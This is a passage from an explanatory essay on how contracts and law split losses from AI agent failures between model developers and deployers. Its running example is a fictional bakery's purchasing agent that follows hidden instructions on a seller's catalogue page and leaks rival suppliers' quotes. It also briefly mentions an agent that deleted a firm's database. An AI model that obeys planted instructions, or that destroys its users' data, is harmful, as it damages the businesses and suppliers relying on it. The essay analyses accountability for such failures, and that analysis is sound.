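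*w*ᵢ × ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

Both equations can hold only if *w*ᵢ = 1 for every member. But the fractions have to add up to 1, so this is impossible for a team of two or more.

Border notes that this short version covers only smooth sharing rules, and that a contract might use sudden penalties instead. The full proof rules those out too. Since nobody can tell who slacked, every member must lose enough from a shortfall to be deterred from slacking. These penalties add up to more than the shortfall, but a contract that always pays out exactly what the team produced can reduce total pay only by the shortfall itself.

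Sharing the loss can still help. Suppose that removing *n* percentage points of risk costs either party $31.25 × *n*² per customer, and that their efforts do not overlap. (The developer's work costs more here than in the earlier example, to keep the two sides equal.) Each point removed is worth $500, so it is best for each party to remove 8 points, at a cost of $2,000. A party that bears only a fraction of the loss removes that fraction of its 8 points.

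| Who bears the loss | Points removed by developer | Points removed by deployer | Yearly saving after costs, per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | 0 | 8 | $2,000 |
| Half each | 4 | 4 | $3,000 |
| Developer only | 8 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Each bears the full loss | 8 | 8 | $4,000 |

Splitting the charge evenly between the two parties removes as much risk as charging only one, at half the cost, because each party's first few points of risk reduction are the cheapest.

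The last row requires what Holmstrom calls a scheme that does not balance the budget. When Pellow's agent fails, Pellow and the developer would each lose $50,000. The suppliers would receive $50,000 in compensation, and the other $50,000 would have to go to an outsider, since returning it to either party would weaken that party's incentive to take precautions. But a report of the failure would cost Pellow and the developer $100,000 together, so they could offer the suppliers $60,000 to keep quiet, and everyone but the outsider would be better off.

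Holmstrom's result also depends on effort being hidden. If an auditor could confirm that the developer had done the training, or that Pellow's manager had read the requests, a contract could tie payment directly to that work.

### A developer that moves first

The developer trains its model before Pellow connects any tools, and it can predict what customers will do afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this sequence. A "generalist" (here the developer) develops a general-purpose technology, and a "specialist" (here the deployer) adapts it to a particular use. The two firms first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then invests in the technology, and the specialist decides how much to add.

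In one illustration, the generalist is to receive 80% of the revenue. It brings the technology to a performance level of 21, and the specialist raises this to 25. Revenue is also 25, so the generalist gets 20 and the specialist gets 5. Specialists in the model can contribute, free-ride by selling the technology as it is, or abstain. The option to abstain gives them bargaining power, because the generalist earns nothing from their market if they do.

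The same researchers added safety rules in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which the journal PNAS published in 2026. The game now has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the deployer's finished product, or for both.
2. The two firms agree on the developer's share of the revenue, written δ.
3. The developer invests, bringing safety to a level β₀.
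4. The deployer adds to this, bringing safety to a final level β₁.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms divide as agreed. If either firm has withdrawn, both get nothing.

The full model also lets the firms invest in performance. In its simplest form, with safety alone and all the constants set to 1, the payoffs are

developer: δβ₁ − β₀²
deployer: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Revenue rises steadily with safety, while each firm's costs rise faster and faster as it contributes more. If the firms split revenue equally and there is no rule, each contributes 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50.

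Now the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can then invest nothing, because the deployer has to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Reaching 0.49 is still just worthwhile for the deployer, so it stays, and the product ends up less safe than before. Without the rule, investing nothing would have cut the developer's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.125, because the deployer would still have added only 0.25.

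| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but the formulas show that a weaker rule, with a minimum of 0.38, lowers safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the developer goes back to its ordinary contribution, because the deployer's forced effort no longer makes up for the loss of the developer's own. Stricter rules raise safety, and at 0.60 the product is safer than it was without a rule, but the developer still cuts its contribution by four-fifths and leaves the deployer with no profit.

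Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this simple form, some weak minimum backfires unless one firm takes all the revenue. In the version with performance, they proved the same for quadratic costs whenever both firms would invest in both qualities without a rule. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms chose the revenue split after learning the rule, and some minimums still backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried. In their model, a minimum never backfires when it applies only to the developer.

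Their remedy is to set suitable minimums for both firms. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more. The firms could not have reached this result with a promise, because the deployer moves last and would earn more by adding only 0.25. The developer foresees this and also invests less. Under a binding rule, each can invest knowing that the other must too.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares weak rules on deployers to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while suppliers have no duties, in which case the suppliers may relax their own checks. This effect has not been measured in an actual AI market, though it is plausible. The analysis mostly considers one developer and one deployer, but a developer that cut back on safety might lose business to competitors.

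### From minimum standards to forfeitures

Unlike a required minimum level of safety, a stake lets Pellow choose how much care to take and pay when something goes wrong. This difference can remove the backfiring effect. Suppose the deployer in the simple model faces no minimum, but expects to lose 0.2 for each unit by which final safety falls short of 1. It now adds 0.35 instead of 0.25, whatever the developer has done. Cutting back would not make the deployer add more, so the developer still contributes 0.25, and final safety rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

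The effect can return if the marketplace takes the stake of every agent that scores below a threshold on a safety test. For a deployer that cannot afford to lose the stake, the threshold works like a legal minimum, and the developer can rely on the deployer to meet it.

Overlapping precautions cause a similar problem. In the example where approvals and training catch some of the same mistakes, at *s* = 0.3 each party acts only if the other does not. The developer moves first, so it can skip the fix and leave its customers to pay for approvals. Its expected forfeitures are the same as if it had made the fix and its customers had dropped approvals, but it saves the $1 million the fix would have cost.

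Another difference makes Pellow's stake less likely to lead the developer to cut back. In the model, the developer earns a share of revenue that rises with safety, so it has a reason to invest even without a rule. Pellow pays a flat $24,000 a year, and the developer probably takes few precautions for wholesale purchasing, so it has little to cut. At *s* = 0, the stake is more likely to leave the developer's precautions unchanged.

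The argument for duties on both firms applies better here. Approvals and retraining catch different mistakes, and a business that bears its own part of the loss has a reason to keep taking precautions whatever the other does. Laufer cautions that the model does not settle which instrument governments should use, such as liability, audits or taxes. The model also gives no direct estimate of the best *s*.

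### The case for charging only the deployer

The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that regulation works best when it puts full responsibility on "the single party most capable of preventing harms", regardless of fault. A firm that cannot escape blame will spend money on reducing harm instead of on procedures that make it look blameless. One reader adds that liability based on negligence can discourage a company from studying its own product's dangers, since the evidence might later be used against it. Another objects that companies could put risky models into shell firms with no assets, though requiring a stake would largely solve that problem.

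The essay's "deployer", however, is whoever runs the model. In its examples, Anthropic is responsible for Claude even when Claude runs on Google's hardware, and Google is responsible for the open-weight model Kimi if Google runs it. Under this rule, the developer of Pellow's hosted model would seem to pay. Pellow would pay only if Pellow ran an open-weight model, which Pellow could also retrain.

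There are better arguments for charging a business like Pellow. It knows what the agent is for, it is the last to act before harm occurs, and it decides whether to use an agent. If the developer paid for every forfeiture, Pellow could let the agent deal with unknown sellers or place twice as many orders, and keep the profit from the extra risk. A developer that charged everyone the same price would also make careful customers pay for forfeitures caused by careless ones.

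De Chiara and colleagues find the same carelessness in their model. When the developer is liable and the operator has little reputation to lose, the operator never checks the system's answer and goes ahead whenever it is favourable. Charging only the operator can therefore be the better rule, even though the developer then invests nothing in accuracy, but only where checking is worth its cost and the system is already moderately accurate. In their numerical example, this means systems whose information is sound between about 14% and 65% of the time before any investment. Below that range, nobody uses the system under either rule. Above it, charging the developer does better because the developer then invests in further accuracy. If their model is right, the case for charging only the deployer should weaken as AI systems improve, though the percentages come from invented costs and are little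 guide to any real system.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider splitting the liability. A larger share for the operator improves checking but discourages the developer from investing, so the best split depends on which matters more. Pellow's example has the same trade-off, and in some versions of it the deployer should pay for everything. If the training fix cost $2.5 million instead of $1 million, it would still be worth making, but the developer would make it only if it bore more than 62.5% of the loss. Pellow would stop its approvals once the developer's share reached 50%, so no split would produce both precautions. The total cost would be $8 million a year if only Pellow and the other customers paid, compared with $8.5 million if the developer paid.

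The number of customers matters as much as the cost of the fix. At the original cost of $1 million, the fix is worth making only if at least 250 customers have the same problem. If only 200 bakeries used such agents, the fix would save them $800,000 in total, less than it cost. The developer would then be right not to fix the model, and making the developer bear more than half of the loss would only end the approvals.

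## What standard contracts send back to the developer

A contract can set the developer's share of a forfeiture, *s*, in advance. Pellow accepted its developer's standard terms when it opened its account, as small customers usually do. Pellow's developer is fictional, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish their business contracts, so anyone can work out who would bear a $50,000 loss under them.

Suppose the dishonest seller's hidden text has made Pellow's agent reveal the rival suppliers' quotes. The marketplace has taken the stake, and Pellow asks the company that trained the model to reimburse Pellow for the loss.

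### A claim under Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them first. The message that leaked the quotes was a model output that Pellow's harness sent without review.

Pellow can recover money for breach of contract only if Anthropic broke a promise, and Anthropic makes few. It promises to obey the laws that apply to providing the service, to keep customers' information confidential, and to give 30 days' notice if it ends the contract for its own convenience. It makes no promise about how well the model behaves. It supplies the service and the outputs "as is", and expressly declines to warrant that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. So if someone tricks the model, Anthropic has not broken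 a promise, and Pellow cannot recover its loss for breach of contract.

A claim under the confidentiality promise would probably fail, because Anthropic itself disclosed nothing to the rival seller. The promise does cover the leaked quotes, since whatever a customer sends to the model counts as its confidential information. But the model returned its text to Pellow's own harness, which then messaged the seller with Pellow's credentials.

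Pellow might also look to the indemnity, Anthropic's promise to defend customers against certain outside claims and pay the resulting judgments. It covers only claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or its outputs, violated someone's intellectual property. A supplier might call its quotes trade secrets, which lawyers usually treat as intellectual property. But Anthropic excludes claims that arise from data the customer provided, and Pellow provided the quotes. The indemnity also covers court judgments and settlements that Anthropic has approved, whereas Pellow lost its money through a marketplace adjudicator's decision.

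Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that follow when it suspends a customer's access, which it may do if, for example, it believes the service is under attack or one of its own suppliers cuts it off. If access stopped after the agent had ordered flour but before it had paid, Pellow's staff would have to notice and make the payment themselves. Otherwise the flour supplier could claim the stake, even though Pellow did not cause the interruption.

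### Direct and consequential loss

If Pellow did prove a breach, two more clauses would reduce what it could recover. Anthropic excludes "consequential" and "indirect" losses, and it caps its liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Both clauses apply to claims for negligence and breach of contract, except where the law overrides them.

A direct loss follows naturally from a breach, while a consequential loss depends on the victim's particular circumstances. In the classic English case, *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because an idle mill was not the ordinary result of a late delivery and, in its view, the miller had not told the carrier about the special circumstances.

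A developer would compare Pellow's stake to the idle mill, since most businesses that use a language model have no deposit on a marketplace. Pellow could reply that a purchasing agent that wrongs suppliers will naturally cost its owner money, and that the stake affects only how much and how soon. An arbitrator could accept either argument, though the developer's seems stronger.

A buyer can usually improve its position by telling the seller in advance what a failure would cost, as the miller should have done. An email about the $50,000 stake would not help Pellow much, because Anthropic's exclusion of consequential losses applies even if the party at fault was warned of them in advance.

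### What OpenAI's agreement changes

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 likewise makes the customer responsible for all activity under the customer's account, and "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, the new version applies to OpenAI's API and its ChatGPT products for businesses, and only a heading changed in late May 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the same exclusion of indirect loss from the new version and gives the same cap of twelve months' spending.

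Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI makes a promise about performance, warranting that the service will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" when customers use it as agreed. In the 2023 predecessor, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, "Documentation" meant the documentation that OpenAI gave customers or made public. Pellow could point to the Model Spec, which by default gives a catalogue page no authority to instruct the agent.

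The argument is weak even if the Spec counts as documentation. OpenAI presents the Spec as a goal that its models do not fully meet, and one lapse among thousands of orders hardly shows that the whole service failed to match its description. OpenAI also declines to guarantee that it will correct defects. Pellow would have a better case if the technical documentation made a definite claim that turned out to be false, such as that a certain setting stops the model from calling a tool. An engineer could test such a claim and show an arbitrator the result.

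OpenAI also lifts its liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes this exception from the current version of the terms. Gross negligence is roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care. A developer that knew a new version was emptying customers' bank accounts and kept selling it might be grossly negligent. A developer whose model sometimes follows instructions in hidden text almost certainly would not be, because every leading developer's models have this fault to some degree. Anthropic's terms contain no equivalent exception.

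| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | The service matches its documentation |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims about the customer's data, or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Claims about the customer's application or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |
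| Indirect loss | Excluded | Excluded, except for gross negligence and a few other breaches |
| Cap on other losses | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence and a few other cases |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration |

### When the customer has to pay the developer

A failure can cost the customer more than the stake, because the customer also indemnifies OpenAI. Under the May 2025 text, Pellow must cover OpenAI's costs when an outsider brings a claim related to a "Customer Application", which is anything the customer has built on the API, including Pellow's purchasing agent.

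Suppose a rival supplier thinks its share of the forfeited stake was too small and sues OpenAI as well as Pellow. Defending OpenAI costs $20,000, and the supplier wins $10,000 from it. Pellow has to pay both sums:

$50,000 + $20,000 + $10,000 = $80,000.

The twelve-month cap does not protect Pellow here, because it excludes indemnities. OpenAI bears none of the loss, and Pellow must also pay the outsider's claim, which might otherwise have given OpenAI a reason to improve the model. OpenAI bears the cost of that claim only if Pellow cannot pay.

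Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to the customer's inputs and other data, or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies and restrictions. It probably wouldn't cover a claim about a wrong order, but it might cover a claim about the leak, because the quotes were data that Pellow had put into the model. Neither side has to cover claims to the extent that they arise from the other's fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement.

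### How much could come back

Without a breach by the developer, the recovery under contract is zero. With a proven breach, and a loss that counts as direct, the cap sets the maximum. Pellow pays $24,000 a year, so it recovers at most

$24,000 / $50,000 = 48% of the forfeiture.

Let *q* be the chance that Pellow both proves a breach and persuades the arbitrator that the loss is direct. The developer's expected share is then

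*s* = *q* × 0.48.

The developer will make the $1 million training fix only if its share exceeds 25%, which requires *q* to exceed 0.25 / 0.48, or about 52%. Because *q* is the product of Pellow's chances on two separate questions, each chance would need to be about 72% if they are equal.

Those odds are far better than either contract seems to offer. Suppose, generously, that Pellow has a 30% chance of proving a breach and a 50% chance of having the loss count as direct. Then *q* is 15% and the developer's expected share is 7.2%, or $3,600 per forfeiture. The fix would cost the developer $1 million and prevent $4 million of forfeitures a year, of which the developer would save 7.2%, or $288,000.

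Even the 7.2% depends on customers bringing their claims. Anthropic's American customers must first try for 45 days to settle the dispute informally and then go before a single arbitrator in San Francisco. If that cost Pellow $10,000 in lawyers' fees and time, Pellow would need a better than 42% chance of success to justify pursuing a claim worth at most $24,000. With a 15% chance, Pellow would drop the claim and the developer would pay nothing. Under Anthropic's terms, customers also waive the right to take part in a class action, in which a thousand people with the same complaint could share the cost of one case.

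The maximum depends on how much the customer spends on the model, which may have little to do with how much harm its agent can do.

| Fees in the previous 12 months | Most the customer can recover of $50,000 | Chance of success needed for an expected share of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 12% | Impossible |
| $12,500 | 25% | 100% |
| $24,000 | 48% | 52% |
| $50,000 or more | 100% | 25% |

If Pellow lost its stake three months after opening its account, it would have paid only $6,000 and would be in the first row. It would also move up the table if the developer cut its prices. At half the price, Pellow could recover at most half as much, while the marketplace would still take the full $50,000.

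Developers have a good reason for a cap. They sell the same model at the same price to a bakery with a $50,000 stake and to a trading firm with a $5 million one, and they usually don't know what each customer has promised or to whom. Without a limit, a customer could post a huge stake and leave the developer to insure it for free. The sums are large even for customers like Pellow. If the developer paid for every forfeiture by 1,000 such customers, it would owe about $10 million a year out of fees of $24 million, and it would have to raise its price by around $10,000 per customer to break even.

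That argument supports some limit on liability, and perhaps a higher price for customers who want more cover. It does not justify a developer promising nothing about how the model behaves, because a cap would already limit the cost of such a promise.

### How usual these terms are

Limits like these are standard in software contracts and long predate language models. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts a clause of this type on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 83%. The count is rough. It includes consumer services such as Tinder, and one of its examples is a notice from the teaching site Skillshare that third parties are responsible for their own privacy practices, which does not exclude indirect loss. It is therefore weak evidence of how often AI developers use such clauses, or how high they set their caps.

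Google Cloud's standard terms were similar in 2025, with a cap at twelve months' fees, an indemnity for intellectual property claims that extended to generated output, and a promise not to train models on customers' data without permission. Google also sells access to other developers' models, and advertises a catalogue of more than 200 models from Google Cloud and its partners. A deployer that buys a model this way needs to find out which company made which promise, because the company it pays may not be the one that can retrain the model.

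OpenAI's 2023 terms, written when it mainly sold models that answered questions, already had the twelve-month cap, the promise to match the documentation and the customer's indemnity for its own applications. A person usually had to act on a wrong answer before it could cost anyone money. An agent can place an order itself, so the same clauses now cover losses that nobody had a chance to stop.

### When the developer supplies the whole agent

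OpenAI applies similar terms to agents that it builds and runs itself, although developers often defend such terms by saying that the customer builds the application and knows its purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of "dots and related agentic features" responsible for the actions those features take on their behalf, including purchases. ConductAtlas traces these responsibilities to a revision on 30 September.

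Dots are personal assistants inside ChatGPT that handle ongoing tasks without waiting for a request each time. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a lower price for a television the user has bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. By 2 December 2026, OpenAI offered dots on its Plus, Pro and two Business plans and had turned them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise.

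The clause probably does not cover Pellow's agent, which Pellow built on a hosted model through an API. OpenAI does not define "related agentic features", but it covers the API in a separate section that has an intellectual property indemnity and no rule about agents' actions. The general clause on account activity would still make Pellow responsible.

If Pellow used a dot to buy its flour instead, the developer would control far more of the agent than it does now, but Pellow would still be responsible for every purchase. OpenAI also expects users to set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. So a user who left a dot unsupervised for a week would have trouble arguing that the developer alone was to blame.

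The same terms make users "solely responsible" for what they do through apps, the connections that let ChatGPT act on other companies' websites. OpenAI does not develop or verify third-party apps. If a faulty connection to the marketplace doubled an order, Pellow would have to seek compensation from whoever made the app, under another contract.

Customers who build agents on beta products have even less protection. In 2026 OpenAI released its Agents API as a public beta. The API supplies a ready-made harness and can also supply the sandbox. OpenAI gives no warranty or indemnity for beta services, and ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a clause from the January 2026 agreement that excludes all liability for them. If Pellow moved its agent to a beta harness and the harness lost track of a payment, Pellow would recover nothing under the contract even if it proved a defect, so the 48% in the earlier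 calculation would fall to zero.

### What the developer learns from a failure

A developer would learn of a forfeiture if it repaid part of it. Otherwise, it may never find out, because its contracts also restrict what it can do with customers' data.

Anthropic may not train its models on anything that business customers send to the service or receive from it. It must also treat that material as confidential, and may use it only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the contract. OpenAI promises not to use a customer's content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI's 2023 text did not include that exception.

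Most businesses want these restrictions. Pellow's prompts contain suppliers' prices, which could otherwise end up in the training data of a model that Pellow's competitors also use. But the restrictions also cover the transcripts in which agents fail. If 200 of the developer's 1,000 purchasing customers lose a stake in a year, the developer holds 200 examples of what goes wrong in wholesale purchasing, at least until it deletes them, but it cannot collect them to train the next version.

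Customers can fill the gap by reporting failures. Anthropic may use any feedback that a customer chooses to give, and OpenAI may use it "without restriction or compensation". It is less clear whether they may use a transcript included in a report, because it is both feedback and protected content. The transcript may also contain other companies' secrets, so Pellow should not just attach it. Pellow could instead write a new catalogue page with invented suppliers and the same kind of hidden instruction, confirm that the agent still follows the instruction, and send that page. The developer could then train on the example without using anyone's data.

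Writing such a report might take an afternoon, and Pellow has only a modest reason to do it. The developer might do nothing with a single report, and if it does improve the model, Pellow's competitors benefit as well. If one customer in twenty writes a report, the developer sees ten cases instead of 200, probably not enough to justify a $1 million project. If contracts required the developer to pay part of each loss, customers would have to describe the failure in order to claim. The developer would learn from the claims even if the sums were too small to influence its budget.

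### An agent vendor in the middle

A deployer that buys a finished agent usually has a contract with the vendor but not with the model's developer. In that case, the vendor is the developer's customer. Under OpenAI's agreement, the vendor is responsible for everything its customers do through its application and must indemnify OpenAI for claims related to that application. A loss reaches the developer only if the deployer recovers it from the vendor and the vendor then recovers it from the developer.

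Each step reduces the developer's expected share. Suppose Pellow buys its agent from a vendor for $36,000 a year, and the vendor's contract has a cap at twelve months' fees. Pellow can recover at most $36,000, or 72% of the stake, from the vendor. If it has a 30% chance of winning that claim, and the vendor has a 30% chance of winning its own claim against the developer, the developer pays in 9% of cases. Its expected share is

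0.3 × 0.3 × 0.72 = 6.5%.

A large vendor has two advantages over Pellow. If it serves 1,000 bakeries and spends $24,000 a year with the developer on each, its cap is $24 million. Repaying 200 bakeries in full for their forfeitures would cost it $10 million, well below that cap. It would also have records of all 200 failures, which would make a defect much easier to prove than Pellow's single case. But the developer would say that the vendor's loss came from its own promises to its customers, and so was consequential.

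Holding a vendor responsible can therefore be useful even when the vendor recovers nothing from the developer. A vendor that paid for forfeitures could protect a thousand businesses by adding a single check on outgoing messages, or by moving them all to a model that better resists hidden instructions.

Some vendors tie their income to results. In 2025 the customer-service company Intercom charged 99 cents for each question that its Fin agent resolved and nothing for the rest. Such pricing rewards a vendor for making its agent more capable, but it does not make the vendor cover the harm a failure causes. If Pellow's vendor charged $2 for each completed order and waived the charge when an order went wrong, it would lose $2 on a failure that cost Pellow $50,000.

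A deployer comparing vendors' guarantees should therefore check whether the vendor refunds its fee or covers the loss. In the example above, a refund of a year's fees would return $36,000 to Pellow, while a refund for one order would return almost nothing. The deployer should also check who decides whether the agent was at fault. A promise to pay for "errors caused by the agent" is worth little if the vendor decides and can blame the customer's instructions.

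### Negotiated contracts

Large customers can ask for changes to published terms, and Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both parties sign. Most negotiated contracts are private, but one set of terms that OpenAI agreed to for American government customers is public. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, approved it on 30 April 2026.

In that version, OpenAI gives up the customer's indemnity entirely, so an agency would not have to pay OpenAI's costs if an outsider sued over the agency's application. OpenAI also states that it will not train models on the agency's content or use it for commercial advantage without explicit agreement, apart from fine-tuning for the agency's own benefit. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it refunds the fees the agency has paid for the unused part. Disputes follow federal contract law instead of going to arbitration.

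OpenAI kept the clauses that matter most to a forfeited stake. The customer is solely responsible for its use of outputs, the only performance warranty is that the service matches its documentation, and liability is capped at twelve months' payments. The government's text adds exceptions to the cap for fraud, for injury or death caused by negligence, and for any other liability the law forbids limiting. A leaked flour price would not fall under the exceptions for fraud or for injury and death.

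This is some evidence that OpenAI does not readily promise good conduct even to a very large buyer. It is weaker evidence about what a determined private customer could obtain, because rules specific to government shaped much of the text. For instance, federal law generally prevents agencies from signing open-ended indemnities, so OpenAI had to drop that clause to make the sale. A private business could not expect the same concession. The approved text is also only a starting point for individual purchases. An agency's order form takes precedence over it, so the parties could agree to a higher cap there.

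Big vendors may have negotiated better terms in private. In January 2026 ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal operations, signed a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its products. According to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026), the companies did not disclose the terms, though the Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow had committed to a certain amount of revenue. A customer that guarantees revenue for three years could use that commitment to negotiate a higher liability cap or a promise about the model's conduct. It is not public whether ServiceNow asked for either.

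Pellow has much less to offer. Its $24,000 a year would hardly pay for the developer's lawyers to work on a special contract, so it will almost certainly get the standard one. A marketplace that requires stakes from hundreds of businesses could negotiate once for all of them.

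## When law reaches the developer despite the contract

Pellow agreed to its developer's liability cap, but the people its agent might hurt did not, so the cap does not reduce any claim the law gives them against the developer. Pellow's own claim for a lost stake is weaker, because Pellow signed the contract and lost only money, under marketplace rules it had accepted. Legislatures write most liability statutes for injured people, so a new statute can greatly strengthen an injured person's claim without helping Pellow's.

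Claims by injured people could still protect Pellow's stake indirectly. The developer's $1 million training fix would prevent 80 failures a year among its 1,000 customers. Suppose one failure in ten also injures an outsider. The fix would then prevent eight injuries a year, and the developer would make it even at *s* = 0 if each injury cost it more than

$1,000,000 / 8 = $125,000.

The developer's contract can cancel this effect if, like OpenAI's, it makes customers repay what outsiders win in claims over their applications.

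### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that firms place on the EU market or first put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. A model released in November 2026 therefore starts under the old rules, but a later update that substantially changes the model could bring it under the new ones.

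Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) found that they were at very different stages in June and that Hungary had already finished. No court has yet applied these rules to an AI agent.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove only that a product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, even when customers reach it over a network. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name, or develops it for their own use. The model's developer almost certainly qualifies. So does an agent vendor that sells under its own brand, as *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, points out. Pellow built its agent for its own use, so it is probably a manufacturer too, and the directive could increase its liability.

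When a defective model makes the whole agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Neither can avoid liability by blaming an attacker who exploited the defect, such as a seller who hides instructions in a catalogue page. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

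The developer can defend itself by trying to prove that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but this would hardly work for prompt injection, which is a well-known problem. It can also argue that the fault lay in the agent's design and not in the model. A developer would probably use this second defence often, because deployers choose the tools and permissions that turn a model's mistake into damage.

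Open-weight models can leave the deployer more exposed. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a business that builds such software into a product is solely liable for the software's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model. A business that substantially changes a model by retraining it can become the manufacturer of the modified version, though it can escape liability for a defect in a part its changes did not affect.

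### Could a forfeited stake count as damage?

Pellow's forfeiture fails nearly every condition for compensation.

| | What the directive covers | Pellow's lost stake |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Human beings, or someone claiming in their place | Pellow is a company |
| Damage | Death or injury, damage to property, loss of data | An adjudicator took Pellow's money |
| Use | Not property used only for work, or any data used for work | The stake served only Pellow's business |
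| Contract terms | Cannot limit an injured person's claim | Pellow is not an injured person, so the cap can apply |

The recitals also state that "pure economic loss" (money lost without injury or property damage) does not trigger liability by itself. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* says, "The rules don't help companies bring suits." If Pellow were a self-employed baker instead of a company, it would meet the first condition but not the others. A self-employed miller who lost business because of the leaked quotes would have the same problem. PocketOS, the car-rental software firm whose database an agent deleted, could not have claimed for its business data either.

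A forfeited stake might be covered in one unusual case, because the directive covers financial losses that follow from an injury, such as lost income. Suppose a defective agent overheats an oven and burns a self-employed baker, who spends a week in hospital, misses a payment and loses a stake. The baker could argue that the forfeiture resulted from the injury. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on national rules for calculating compensation.

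A company might also recover part of a stake through recourse, a claim that one liable firm makes against another after compensating the victim. Suppose a photo-storage company's agent deletes a family's private pictures because of a defect in the model. Restoring them costs $3,000, and an adjudicator pays the family that amount from the company's stake. The company could argue that it has compensated the family and ask the developer to contribute. It would have no similar claim for any part of the stake that went to a common treasury.

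The directive leaves recourse to national law, and its ban on limiting liability by contract protects only the injured person. A developer would therefore argue that the liability cap in its contract still applies between the two firms. The other firm could reply that the directive expressly lets firms waive recourse against small software makers, and that the EU could have included large developers if it had wanted to protect them too. Both readings are plausible, and no court has chosen between them.

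In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The directive might have helped Pellow obtain evidence, but it would not have removed the limits in Pellow's contract.

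### When the AI Act makes a customer the provider

The AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, gives duties to firms according to their role. The heaviest fall on the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants. Under Article 25, as adopted in 2024, another firm takes over the provider's role if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
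- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Buying flour is not a high-risk use, but if Pellow bought a general office assistant and set it to rank job applicants, Pellow would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would lose that role for Pellow's version, but would still have to supply information and reasonable technical access unless it had clearly ruled out such a use beforehand. A developer can therefore avoid much of this duty by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

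Retraining a general-purpose model rarely changes who counts as the provider of the model itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a firm becomes the provider only if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Pellow's $15,000 retraining project would use far less. The Commission has also been preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, an information exchange for parliaments in the EU.

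Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet because a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The package took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as recruitment. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

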